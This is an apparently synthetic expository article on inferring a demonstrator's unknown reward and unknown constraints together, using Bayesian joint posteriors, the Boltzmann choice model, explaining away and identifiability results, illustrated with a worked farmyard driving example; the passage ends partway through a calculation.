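# Inferring Unknown Rewards and Unknown Constraints Together from Demonstrations

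## Rewards, constraints and what demonstrations leave unknown

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning and control theory in which a program (the learner) learns how to act by watching a person or another machine (the demonstrator). It helps the learner to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and which limits the demonstrator had to respect. Most methods infer one of these and take the other as given, although the learner often knows neither.

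A van driver makes a delivery across a farmyard every morning. The straight way to the barn crosses a patch of grass, but the driver always takes the track around it. A robot that is to take over the deliveries needs to know why. Ten mornings of detours would look much the same whether the farmer has banned vehicles from the grass or the driver merely dislikes the bumpy ride and would cross if the track were flooded.

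### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process. It has states (where the van is), actions (which way it goes next) and probabilities for which state follows each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier route. The process also assigns a reward, which is a number, to each state and action, and the demonstrator tries to make the total reward large. Many models reduce later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Researchers often simplify the reward to a weighted sum of features, such as metres driven and metres of grass crossed. The weights, w, are the unknown reward parameters. A driver who dislikes grass has a negative weight on metres of grass crossed.

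A constraint, written C, is a limit that must hold however much reward breaking it would bring. A hard constraint names states or actions that must never occur, such as a wheel touching the grass. A budget constraint is looser. It assigns a constraint cost to each state and action and limits the expected total. A Markov decision process with such limits is called a constrained Markov decision process. For example, a farmer who accepts one crossing of the grass a month on average has set a budget. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that single trips may exceed the limit as long as the average stays within it. If the limit drops to the lowest possible constraint cost, usually zero, the budget constraint becomes a hard one.

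A demonstration is a record of the states and actions on one trip. To draw conclusions from it, the learner needs a model of how demonstrators choose. The usual one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With a hard constraint added, the probability of a route ξ is

P(ξ | w, C) = exp(β R(ξ; w)) / Z(w, C) if ξ respects C, and 0 if it does not.

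Here R(ξ; w) is the total reward of the route, and Z(w, C) is the sum of exp(β R) over all permitted routes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β measures how closely the demonstrator sticks to the best route. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. A demonstrator who chooses this way is called a Boltzmann demonstrator. Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy, by choosing the distribution over routes that matches the average features of the observed routes and adds no further preference. The formula is exact only when each action has one possible outcome, and is otherwise an approximation.

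Ten mornings of detours around the farmyard grass are strong evidence against a driver with no ban to obey and no dislike of grass, but they barely distinguish a ban from a strong dislike. Suppose the straight route is worth 10 and the detour 9, as in a shortest-path example by Liu and colleagues, and β is 1. A driver with neither a ban nor a dislike would take the detour with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, so ten detours in a row would have a probability of about two in a million. Under a ban, ten detours have probability 1. Under a dislike worth 5 points, the straight route is worth only 5, the driver takes the detour 98% of the time, and ten detours have probability 83%. If the dislike is worth 10 points, that probability rises to 99.9%.

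A Bayesian learner handles this by starting with a prior, the probability it gives each explanation before seeing any data. It multiplies each explanation's prior by the probability of the data under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Any reason to believe in the dislike weakens the case for the ban, so when reward and constraints are both unknown, the learner needs a joint posterior, with a probability for each pair of w and C.

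### Two inverse problems, each with one unknown held fixed

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward and assumes that there are no unknown constraints. It goes back to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked which function a given controller is optimal for. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell extended the question to Markov decision processes in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Even without constraints, the problem has no unique answer, because every behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. Each method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among rewards.

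The approach works at scale. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide from rewards learned this way. For recommending routes, it may not matter much whether drivers avoid a street because they must or because they prefer to. But an inverse reinforcement learner can explain avoidance only through the reward, so in the farmyard it will always infer a dislike of grass.

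Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the constraints and takes the reward as known. Scobee and Sastry (2019) introduced the maximum-likelihood version in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a nominal reward, which is assumed to be known. It can be generic, such as "minimise time to the goal", or a baseline learned earlier from the same system. They give every candidate constraint the same prior probability, so the most probable constraint is the one under which the demonstrations are most likely.

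With the reward fixed, exp(β R) for the observed routes is the same under every constraint that permits them, and only Z can change. Forbidding a high-reward route that nobody took makes Z smaller, which makes the observed routes more probable. In the farmyard, Z is e¹⁰ + e⁹ without a ban and e⁹ with one. The best constraint is therefore the one that forbids the untaken routes with the highest total probability under the reward alone. On its own, this rule forbids everything outside the demonstrations, so Scobee and Sastry add one forbidden state, action or feature at a time and stop when the fit improves by less than a set threshold.

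Scobee and Sastry's first test used 100 simulated demonstrations on a 9-by-9 grid. The method found constraints of all three kinds but missed a forbidden diagonal move, because nobody heading for the goal would have wanted to make it. A constraint can be detected from behaviour only when it is binding, meaning that it changes what the demonstrator does. In the second test, 16 volunteers walked round an obstacle on the floor. The method located the obstacle, but it missed some of the blocked cells and wrongly marked three others. It could do this because Scobee and Sastry had first learned the nominal reward from a separate set of walks across the same floor with no obstacle. The farmyard observer has no such record from before the grass was there. Even with one, the method would attribute every change in behaviour to a constraint, including changes caused by a new dislike.

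An inverse reinforcement learner infers a dislike and an inverse constrained reinforcement learner infers a ban from the same ten mornings, because each method assumes its kind of explanation before any data comes in.

### Why the two are wanted separately

A learned ban and a learned dislike predict the same driver's routes on the same yard equally well, but their predictions can differ when something changes. Liu and colleagues show this by lowering the value of the second-best route. Suppose the track floods and the detour is now worth 1 instead of 9. A robot that has learned a ban still takes the detour, while one that has learned a dislike worth 5 points compares 10 − 5 with 1 and drives over the grass. If the farmer did forbid driving on the grass, the second robot has broken a rule; if not, the first has lost most of the value of the trip.

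The same issue arises with new people, who may share constraints but have different rewards. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, describe drivers who differ in route and style but all keep their distance from other cars and stay in lane. A learner that infers these shared constraints from drivers turning left and right can use them to go straight on, a task that nobody demonstrated. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulate agents that each assume everyone follows the same norms but has their own desires. When another agent passes up something it should want, such as apples on someone else's land, the observer treats this as evidence of a norm and combines such evidence across the whole population.

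People seem to make a similar distinction early in life. In *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, Liu and Sun (2018) showed 13-month-old infants an actor who kept choosing one object over another. The infants looked longer when that actor later switched, but they did not expect a second actor to share the preference. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) had 104 children aged three and a half help set up a tea party. The children gave up their own choice more often after hearing "we always use" an item than after hearing that someone felt like using it. The effect was modest, with an average of 0.56 conforming choices out of two after the norm and 0.37 after the preference.

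A constraint differs from a dislike in that no reward, however large, would make the demonstrator violate it. It doesn't have to apply generally. A speed limit is a constraint even though it covers only one road, while potholes are merely disliked, even though nearly everyone dislikes them. A constraint can also depend partly on taste. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, treat the distance a robot must keep from obstacles as a constraint, although the proper distance depends both on whether the obstacles are glass or metal and on what the user is comfortable with. If other people also keep away from something, that is useful evidence of a constraint, but not proof.

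### When a known reward is plausible

The practical reason to assume a known reward is that many combinations of reward and constraints explain the same demonstrations, and fixing the reward reduces their number. Peng and Billard defend this assumption for robot tasks where the aim is the shortest path or the shortest time to a goal. It is reasonable for a robot arm that an engineer has programmed to reach a target quickly, because the engineer wrote down the objective and only the obstacles are in doubt.

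It is much less safe with people, even when they have an obvious reason to hurry. Ziebart and colleagues compared their learned reward with a model that always predicts the fastest route, on 7,403 taxi trips that they had kept out of training. The fastest-route prediction matched at least 90% of the distance actually driven on 43% of trips, and the learned reward managed 53%. Professional drivers, then, departed noticeably from the fastest route on more than half of their journeys. Ziebart and colleagues assume that drivers weigh time against safety, stress, fuel and wear on the car. A constraint learner with "shortest time" as its nominal reward would have no room for any of these. A fast street that taxis avoid because it is stressful would look like a street they may not enter. (The learned reward also missed on nearly half of the trips, so a better reward model shrinks this problem without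 removing it.)

Lindner and colleagues call the assumption "often unrealistic" for real applications and use driving as their main example. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, make a similar objection, noting that some drivers are aggressive, some are cautious, and some take a longer road for the scenery. Household work is harder still because it has no standard objective like travel time. Someone clearing a kitchen trades speed against noise, breakages and their own idea of order. If that person never puts a certain pan in the dishwasher, the dishwasher might damage it, or they might just like washing it by hand.

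### Where the field stands

Liu and colleagues describe learning rewards and constraints together as "relatively unexplored". They say this is because each inverse problem is already ambiguous, and solving both at once compounds the ambiguity. Their summary table of methods has 18 entries, and their chapter on learning both at once covers three lines of work. They also note that the theory of what demonstrations can identify deals mostly with rewards, and that most tests use simulators where the researchers set the constraints themselves.

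Work since the survey has made only partial progress. Shah and colleagues do not assume that the reward is known. They gave their method 20 unlabelled routes across a 6-by-6 grid, half from a simulated walker that likes grass and half from one that likes rocks, with water forbidden to both. The method correctly marked the water as off limits, but it also marked ordinary tiles that neither walker had any reason to visit.

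Control engineers have a parallel approach, constrained inverse optimal control, which tests demonstrations against the mathematical conditions that any optimal path must satisfy. It needs less data than inverse constrained reinforcement learning but usually requires an exact model of how the system moves. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) combines the two approaches and learns how the system moves from the demonstrations, so it doesn't need an exact model. Its main problem assumes the reward is known, and an appendix covers the case where it is unknown.

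## Writing down the joint posterior, with a worked example

Bayes' rule turns the Boltzmann model of a demonstrator into a joint posterior over rewards and constraints. For independent demonstrations ξ₁ to ξₙ, together called D,

P(w, C | D) ∝ P(w, C) · ∏ᵢ exp(β R(ξᵢ; w)) / Z(w, C) if every ξᵢ respects C, and 0 otherwise.

P(w, C) is the prior, and each demonstration contributes one factor to the product. The ∝ ("proportional to") means the learner still has to rescale the results. A single demonstration that violates C rules out every pair containing C, whatever the prior.

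Most published methods compute only part of this posterior. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) infers a distribution over constraints, whereas earlier methods returned a single best guess. Constraint inference of this kind takes the task reward as given, as *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a posterior over rewards instead, using the same Boltzmann model. Learning both would require a way to prefer some combinations of reward and constraint over others, according to *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), and here the prior P(w, C) provides it.

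### How Z ties the two unknowns together

Even if the prior treats w and C as independent, the posterior links them through Z(w, C). The term exp(β R) depends only on w, and the check for violations depends only on C, but Z depends on both because it sums exp(β R) over the routes that C allows. Forbidding a route therefore lowers Z a lot when w gives that route a high reward, and hardly at all when w gives it a low one.

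To see what one demonstration contributes, fix w and compare a constraint C with no constraint at all. The reward of the observed route cancels. If the route respects C, it multiplies the odds in favour of C by

Z(w, no constraint) / Z(w, C) = 1 / (1 − m(w)),

where m(w) is the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator with reward parameters w would take a route that C forbids. Scobee and Sastry rank candidate constraints by exactly this probability, but they evaluate it at one nominal reward. With w unknown, the same detour can be strong evidence for a ban under one value of w and no evidence under another.

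When actions have random outcomes, the formula needs adjusting. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, multiply the exponential by the probability of each transition along the route. Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model one action at a time. The demonstrator picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(α Q\*(s, a)), where α corresponds to β and Q\* is the best total reward obtainable after that action. Q\* depends jointly on the goal and the constraints, so the two remain coupled even though the sum now runs over actions.

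### Two routes across the yard

In the farmyard, suppose the short route across the grass this time gives 2 more units of reward than the long route, before subtracting w, the driver's dislike of crossing. The value of w is 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal prior probability. The farmer has banned vehicles from the grass (C = 1) with prior probability 0.5, independently of w, and β is 1. The long route has a reward of 0, so the short route has a reward of 2 − w. A driver with w = 0 prefers the short route, a driver with w = 2 is indifferent, and a driver with w = 4 or 6 prefers the long route even if crossing is allowed.

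With only two routes, Z is easy to write out. Without a ban it is 1 + exp(2 − w), and with a ban it is 1, because only the long route is left. The probability of the long route is therefore 1 under a ban. Without one it is

P(long route | C = 0, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − w)),

which is the logistic function of w − 2. The learner now watches the driver take the long route ten times in a row.

| Dislike w | One long route, no ban | Ten long routes, no ban | Posterior of w with a ban | Posterior of w with no ban |
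|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.0000000006 | 0.195 | 0.0000000001 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.00098 | 0.195 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.281 | 0.195 | 0.055 |
| 6 | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.195 | 0.163 |
| All | | average 0.279 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The last two columns together are the joint posterior, and their eight entries add up to one. Ten long routes have probability 1 under a ban and 0.279 on average without one. Since a ban and no ban started out equally likely, P(C = 1) is 1 / (1 + 0.279), or 0.78.

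The same table shows what the learner now knows about the dislike, w. If there is a ban, the driver had only one permitted route and would have taken it whatever the value of w, so the ten trips carry no information about w and its mean stays at the prior value of 3.0. If there is no ban, only a strong dislike makes ten detours likely. About three quarters of the probability then goes to w = 6 and nearly all the rest to w = 4, for a mean of 5.5. Because w is now lower on average with a ban than without one, C and w, which were uncorrelated before the first trip, have a correlation of about −0.45.

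### Explaining away

Statisticians call this pattern explaining away. When either of two independent causes could have produced an observed effect, evidence for one makes the other less likely. Before anyone asks the farmer, the mean of w is 3.5. If the farmer confirms the ban, that fully explains the detours, and the mean falls back to 3.0. If the farmer says that anyone may cross, the mean rises to 5.5.

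Learning w also changes the probability of a ban. If we learn that w is 6, the probability drops from 0.78 to 0.55, barely above the prior, because such a driver would nearly always stay on the track even without a ban. If we learn instead that the driver doesn't mind grass at all, a ban becomes almost certain.

A learner that keeps only the two marginals loses the dependence between the ban and w. The marginals are a 22% chance of no ban and a 39% chance that w is 0 or 2. Multiplying them gives about a 9% chance that crossing the yard is allowed and the driver has little against it, which is the case where a robot should take the short cut. After ten detours, the joint posterior puts that case at only 0.02%, even though each condition is still plausible on its own.

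### What a wrongly assumed reward does

A learner that takes the reward as known is much more confident of a ban after the same ten trips. If it assumes w = 2, each detour doubles the odds of a ban, so ten detours make them 1,024 to 1. If it assumes w = 0, as it would if its nominal reward were "shortest time", the odds are about 1.7 billion to 1. Either way P(C = 1) is above 0.999, whereas the joint posterior gives odds of only 3.6 to 1.

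Of 1,000 yards drawn from the prior, we expect 500 to have a ban, and all 500 drivers in them make ten detours. In the 500 yards without a ban, about 140 drivers also make ten detours, almost all of them with a dislike w of 4 or 6. Ten detours are therefore observed in 640 yards, 140 of which have no ban. A learner that assumes w = 0 or w = 2 assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to a ban in all 640, and is wrong in 22% of them. Its calculation is correct given that assumption, but the assumption rules out almost all the drivers who make ten detours without a ban. The learner's high confidence therefore comes from the assumption rather than from the observed trips.

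Assuming too much dislike makes the opposite mistake. A learner certain that w = 6 arrives at 0.55 and understates the case for a ban. (With w = 4 assumed, the answer happens to be 0.78, the same as with w unknown.)

Even a small error in the reward can matter when a method infers constraints from the reward's slope. Zhang and colleagues look for places where the demonstrator stops even though going further would increase the reward, so an error in the slope can suggest a false constraint or hide a real one. They tested this on five simulated robots by replacing the true reward with a neural network trained to predict its values. Violations by the resulting controllers rose on all five. On a four-legged walker with limits on its joint speeds, for example, the average rose from 15.3 to 89.4. Training the network to match the true reward's slopes as well reduced that average to 67.0. Results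 varied considerably between runs on some of the robots. The test was also mild, because the network learned from the true reward's values, which an observer of behaviour never sees.

Inverse reinforcement learning makes the opposite error by assuming that every route was open. In the example, it sets C = 0 and gives a mean dislike of 5.5, whereas the average among the 500 drivers who are obeying a ban is 3.0. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this kind of mistake in general in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. They use the same Boltzmann formula and sum over a "choice set", the options the learner thinks the person had. A constraint can leave the person with fewer options than the learner thinks, and so can inattention. For example, a shopper who overlooks the cheap peanuts and buys the ones in flashy packaging seems to like flashy packaging.

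Freedman and colleagues simulated the mistake on four 20-by-20 grids, with randomly drawn choice sets for the person and the learner. The median loss of reward was zero for every type of error, so the learner often behaved just as well with the wrong set. But sometimes it did much worse. In one case, the simulated person considered only routes ending at the goal and so had to walk through lava. The learner believed that a lava-free route ending elsewhere had also been available, and it inferred badly wrong reward weights. When the learner's set contained everything in the person's set and more, the learner was typically underconfident about the reward. In the farmyard example, it is overconfident instead. The ban leaves the driver a single option, so the learner should conclude nothing about w from the driver's choice, but a learner that ignores the ban puts 75% probability on w = 6.

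### Why the ban gains so slowly

Further detours do raise the probability of a ban, but not by much. It is 0.84 after twenty and 0.96 after a hundred.

| What the learner assumes about w | 1 detour | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 2 | 0.67 | 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| Known to be 6 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 0, 2, 4 or 6 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Any even number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

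A ban predicts every detour with certainty. "No ban" covers four explanations, w = 0, 2, 4 and 6, which each start with a quarter of its probability and make different predictions. The early detours raise the odds of a ban the most because they rule out the weak dislikes. The first detour alone multiplies the odds by 1.6. Ruling out w = 0, 2 and 4 removes three quarters of the starting probability of "no ban", which raises the odds of a ban by a total factor of only 4. The remaining explanation, w = 6, predicts each detour with probability 0.982, so each further detour raises the odds by just 1.8%. Reaching a 99% probability of a ban takes 177 detours, compared with seven for a learner that knows w is 2.

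By contrast, a single crossing takes P(C = 1) to zero, even after a hundred detours. But an observer may wait a long time to see one, since a driver with w = 6 and no ban has a 16% chance of making a hundred trips without crossing. The zero in the formula also makes the method fragile, because a faulty position reading or one lapse by the driver counts as proof that there is no ban. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their own version can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

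The slow climb to certainty depends on the driver's dislike having an upper limit. As the last row of the table shows, the probability of a ban barely rises when that limit is much higher. If w is equally likely to be any even number up to 100, nearly all the prior probability belongs to drivers who would practically never cross. "No ban" then predicts the detours almost as well as a ban does, and a hundred detours move the probability of a ban only from 0.50 to 0.52. In general, if the prior odds are even and the prior gives probability q to dislikes so strong that the driver never crosses, P(C = 1) can never exceed 1 / (1 + q), however long the record. No number of identical trips can distinguish such a dislike from a ban, because both predict the same choices. A detour on a day when crossing would save far more than 2 units would help distinguish them.

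So the largest dislike the learner considers directly affects the answer. Setting this limit to 6 means assuming that no driver minds grass more than three times as much as the short cut is worth.

Doubling the demonstrator's precision, β, to 2 also lowers the probability of a ban after ten detours from 0.78 to 0.69. A precise driver with a dislike of 4 almost never crosses even without a ban, so the detours rule out fewer of the no-ban explanations.

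### Which features the reward and the constraint may use

In the two-route example, crossing the grass can appear in both the reward and the constraint. Other models don't allow this overlap. Peng and Billard, for example, require that the known reward contain no penalty for breaking the unknown constraint. In the two-route example, that means fixing w at 0, which raises P(C = 1) from 0.78 to nearly 1. This modelling choice changes the answer more than any other, and it is easy to make unintentionally by leaving a feature out of the reward.

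Park and colleagues distinguish rewards from constraints by giving them different forms. They split a single demonstration into subtasks. Within each subtask, the reward is 1 at a goal state and 0 elsewhere, and a constraint requires some feature, such as the distance between a clamp and a pipe, to stay within a set margin of its average value. Their model has a joint posterior over goals and constraints, though they plan with its most probable values. A reward of this form cannot express a preference about distances, so if a demonstrator holds the clamp at a steady distance out of habit, the model has to treat the habit as a constraint. That is sensible for fitting clamps to pipes but would be a poor choice for the farmyard.

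Shah and colleagues let the reward and the constraints overlap. Their reward has a weight for every terrain type, including the forbidden water. The method marked water as off limits and also gave it a negative weight, so it explained the same avoidance twice. The demonstrations cannot correct this because, once C rules out water, no permitted route touches it and its weight drops out of the likelihood. The negative weight can only have come from the starting values or from rounds before the constraint was in place.

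Because Shah and colleagues look for a single best answer, they also need a stopping threshold like Scobee and Sastry's. They warn that if the threshold is too low, the algorithm labels a tile forbidden when the walkers merely disliked it. In the two-route example, a ban improves the log-likelihood by 0.018 per trip if w is 6 and by 2.13 if w is 0. With a threshold of 0.01, the algorithm would therefore infer a ban even if w is 6, but with 0.05 it would not. Shah and colleagues tried both thresholds. The joint posterior doesn't need a cut-off because it gives a probability, which is 0.78 in this example.

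The reward and the constraint can share a feature without causing a problem if we know whether the reward favors or penalizes that feature. In two of Zhang and colleagues' robot tasks, the reward favors forward speed and the constraint caps it, so the reward can't be why a robot holds back. The farmyard is harder because the reward and the constraint may both keep the driver off the grass.

Glazier and colleagues go furthest in merging the two. They define a "soft constraint" as a penalty subtracted from the nominal reward, built from the same features. (Liu and colleagues use the term for a budget on expected constraint cost.) If w_N are the nominal weights and w_R the penalty weights, the demonstrator acts on w_N − w_R. The penalties follow by subtraction if w_N is known, but otherwise any split fits equally well, because the behaviour depends only on the difference. Such a penalty counts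 as a dislike here, even if a rule is the reason for it. Glazier and colleagues also convert penalties into probabilities that something is constrained, with larger penalties giving higher probabilities. These measure the strength of the avoidance rather than P(C = 1), since in the example a dislike of 6 is evidence against a ban.

### Choosing the prior

Scobee and Sastry's uniform prior over constraints does little harm when there is only one patch of grass and a ban is as likely as not, but a real yard has hundreds of patches, and crossing most of them is allowed. If the prior probability of a ban is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same ten detours raise it only to 0.28, so a dislike is still more probable than a ban.

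The prior can also link the two unknowns. Drivers may come to dislike what the farmer forbids, or the farmer may ban vehicles from the boggy ground that drivers already dislike. If the probability of a ban rises with w, from 0.2 at w = 0 through 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 at w = 6, the overall prior probability of a ban is still 0.5. After ten detours it is 0.88, because the prior gives little probability to a strong dislike without a ban. The opposite link is equally defensible, since there is no reason to forbid what no one wants to do. Reversing the four probabilities makes the probability of a ban 0.71 after the same ten detours.

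There is some evidence about which link people assume for social rules. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) asked 200 Americans about a diner who might return a tray and a pedestrian who might drop litter. Participants judged how likely it was that a norm existed, what the diner or pedestrian wanted, and what that person would do. They treated desires as dependent on the norm, and for any given desire they still expected the norm to change behaviour. Tan and Ong then built models from these judgements. The conclusions of the model in which norms shape desires and both drive action had an average correlation of 0.94 with the participants' conclusions. The model that treated norm and desire as independent averaged 0.93 and did better in the tray scenario.

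Models that left out one of the causes usually did worse. A model with norms alone reached 0.38 for trays and 0.46 for litter. A model with desires alone reached 0.77 for litter but matched the full model for trays, at 0.94. These results are evidence about how people interpret behaviour, and they don't show how bans and dislikes are correlated among actual drivers. They give some reason to keep both causes in a learner's model, and rather less reason to prefer a linked prior to an independent one.

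## Testing which reward and constraint pairs the data cannot tell apart

After ten detours, the learner in the farmyard still assigns equal probability to the four reward and constraint pairs that include a ban, and more trips will never change that. Pairs that explain the data equally well form a ridge in the likelihood, and their probabilities relative to each other stay the same in the posterior as in the prior.

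An unknown is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would determine it. In this yard, the ban is identifiable as long as w is at most 6, but w is not identifiable if there is a ban. A learner can often find out which unknowns are identifiable before it collects any trips, because identifiability depends mostly on the layout of the yard and on which rewards and constraints are possible.

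### Rewards that fit equally well without a constraint

Even without constraints, adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing if all trips have the same number of steps. (If trips can end early, a bonus for every step favors longer trips.) Doubling every reward and halving β also changes nothing, so a learner that doesn't know the demonstrator's precision cannot learn the scale of the reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, lists both ambiguities.

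Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is less obvious. Pick any number η(s) for each state and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)],

where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. Suppose η is 5 at the farm gate and 0 elsewhere. The driver then earns 5 extra points for any action taken at the gate, and pays 5γ points, times the chance of arriving there, for any action that may lead to the gate. Bonuses and charges cancel along the way. Only the 5 points for starting at the gate remain, and every route from the gate collects those.

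*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that shaping leaves a Boltzmann demonstrator's choices unchanged. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, including everything that follows. The demonstrator picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). Shaping adds the same amount, η(s), to Q(s, a) for every action available in s, so every exp(Q) is multiplied by exp(η(s)), which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Conversely, if two rewards give the same choice probabilities in every state, they differ only by shaping.

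Economists who model repeated choices face the same problem, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two fields. Kang describes the economists' usual remedy, which is to choose an anchor action and set its reward in advance. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the analyst already knows the price of an engine. The observed choice probabilities then give the value of every other action relative to the anchor.

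The two-route yard involves only one decision, so it needs only one anchor. Once the long route's reward is set to 0, the share of mornings on which the driver crosses identifies the reward of crossing, unless a limit lowers that share.

### What a binding limit adds

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how budget constraints change which pairs the data cannot tell apart. They describe behaviour by μ(s, a), the discounted share of time the demonstrator spends taking action a in state s. The demonstrator maximises expected reward minus f(μ), where f is a penalty for being predictable. If f is the negative entropy of the choices, the demonstrator is Boltzmann (β is 1 from here on). A budget constraint requires the average constraint cost, c · μ, to be at most b.

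Under two conditions, a demonstrator with reward r and a budget constraint behaves exactly like an unconstrained demonstrator with reward r − λc, where c is the constraint cost. The multiplier λ sets a penalty on c just high enough to keep the demonstrator within the limit, and it is zero if the limit doesn't bind. A learner that ignores the constraint can therefore recover r − λc at best. The equivalence doesn't show whether r − λc is safe to plan with.

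Slater's condition requires that the demonstrator could try every action in every state and still stay within the limits with room to spare. A hard ban on crossing the grass violates this condition. A Boltzmann driver still crosses the grass occasionally under any finite penalty λ, so no finite λ reproduces the ban.

The other condition is that f is strictly convex, which guarantees a single best way to behave. A perfect optimiser has no such f, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example of the problem this causes. Two actions are worth 0 and 1, and the demonstrator may take the better one at most three quarters of the time. A perfect optimiser takes it exactly three quarters of the time. The matching penalty on the better action is 1, which makes both actions worth 0. Without the limit, an optimiser given those rewards is indifferent between the two actions and may take the limited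 one every time.

Their main theorem covers every reward under which the observed behaviour μ is optimal, given the constraints:

r ∈ ∂f(μ) + U + cone{cᵢ : limit i binds} + cone{−e(s, a) : μ(s, a) = 0}

Here, a cone is the set of all sums of the listed items with non-negative weights, and e(s, a) is the reward function that is 1 for action a in state s and 0 everywhere else.

| Term | Rewards it contributes | When it matters |
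|---|---|---|
| ∂f(μ) | A baseline that fits without any constraint; for a Boltzmann demonstrator, the logarithm of each choice probability | Always |
| U | All potential shaping, including constant shifts | Always |
| cone{cᵢ} | Any extra reward in proportion to the constraint cost of a binding limit | When a limit binds |
| cone{−e(s, a)} | Any reduction in the reward of an action the demonstrator never takes | When some action never occurs |

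The third row shows the new ambiguity. Suppose a limit on crossings binds and we raise the reward for crossing. The driver would now like to cross more often but is already at the limit, so the driver's behavior doesn't change. But if we lower the reward far enough, the driver crosses less often than the farmer allows. The extra rewards therefore extend in only one direction.

The ambiguity in the last row does not arise for Boltzmann demonstrators, who occasionally take every action, but it does under other models of choice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the entropy penalty with one based on squared action probabilities. A demonstrator whose two actions are worth 0 and 2 then never takes the worse one, so any lower reward for that action would fit the data equally well. The result that rewards are identifiable up to shaping therefore depends on a particular model of how people make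 mistakes.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume throughout that the constraint costs and limits are known. If the learner doesn't know them, the set of explanations can only grow, because every reward that fits under the true constraint still fits, and other possible constraints add more rewards.

The theorem implies that the set can grow without bound. Let r₀ be the baseline reward that fits without a constraint. For any reward r′, the difference r′ − r₀ can be treated as a constraint cost (after adding a constant if some entries are negative), with its limit set to the demonstrator's actual total. The limit then binds, and r′ fits because it equals r₀ plus the constraint cost, apart from any added constant. So if a constraint cost may be any function of state and action, every reward is compatible with any Boltzmann demonstrator's behaviour. The learner can make progress only by restricting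 which constraints are possible or by putting a prior on them.

### An L-shaped ridge

The smallest example in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's paper has one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2, and the second action is capped at 3/4 of all choices. In farmyard terms, crossing is worth 2 more than the long route, and the farmer allows it on at most three mornings in four. A Boltzmann driver would cross 88% of the time without the cap, but crosses 75% of the time with it. An observer who ignores the cap infers that crossing is worth only ln 3, or 1.10, more than the long route. This is 0.90 below the true difference, and the shortfall equals the multiplier on the cap. If the observer knows about the cap, the data show only that the difference is at least 1.10.

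Now suppose the observer doesn't know the cap either. Let d be the reward difference in favour of crossing and b the cap. The driver crosses with frequency

share = min(logistic(d), b), where logistic(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

An observed share of 3/4 fits d = 1.10 with any cap b of at least 0.75, and the driver then crosses as often as they like. It also fits b = 0.75 with any d above 1.10, and the farmer's cap then keeps the driver from crossing more often. Plotted with d on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, these pairs form an L with its corner at (1.10, 0.75).

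Even unlimited data determine only that the share is 3/4, so the split of probability between the two arms depends on the prior. Suppose d is uniform between 0 and 4 and b is uniform between 0.5 and 1. To compare the arms, take a narrow band of shares of width ε around 3/4.

If the cap binds, b must fall in the band, which has probability 2ε, and d must be above 1.10, which has probability 2.90/4 = 0.725. The product is 1.45ε.

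If the cap is slack, d must produce a share in the band. The logistic curve has slope 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 at a share of 0.75, so the band corresponds to an interval of d with length ε/0.1875, or 5.33ε, and probability 1.333ε. The cap must also be above 0.75, which has probability 0.5. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.667ε.

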